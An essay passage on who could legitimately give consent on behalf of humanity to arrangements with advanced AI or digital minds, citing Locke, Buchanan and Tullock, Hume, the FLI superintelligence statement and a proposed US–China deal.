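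### Who could say yes for humanity

Humanity has never made a founding agreement like the one Locke describes, so a worldwide majority would have no obvious right to bind everyone else. If 90% of about eight billion people approved of an arrangement with digital minds, 800 million might still object, and they could be the majority in some countries. The practice of free, prior and informed consent suggests asking peoples separately, through their own institutions, rather than as one electorate.

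At present a company could start such an arrangement without asking anyone. Buchanan and Tullock considered a rule that would let any one member of a group commit all the others, and found that it exposed people to the greatest harm from one another's decisions. In their example, anyone in a town could order road repairs at the taxpayers' expense.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Public buy-in is something like consent, but the statement doesn't specify what percentage of the public must agree or who would measure it.

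In 2026, Forethought imagined a deal between the United States and China that would leave the decision to two governments, whose countries have only about a fifth of the world's population. Hume made a similar complaint about the English revolution of 1688, in which the majority of a group of seven hundred changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million people.

A public vote, like a deal between rival powers, may need to come early, because people who already depend on advanced AI for their income or medical care may find it much harder to say no.
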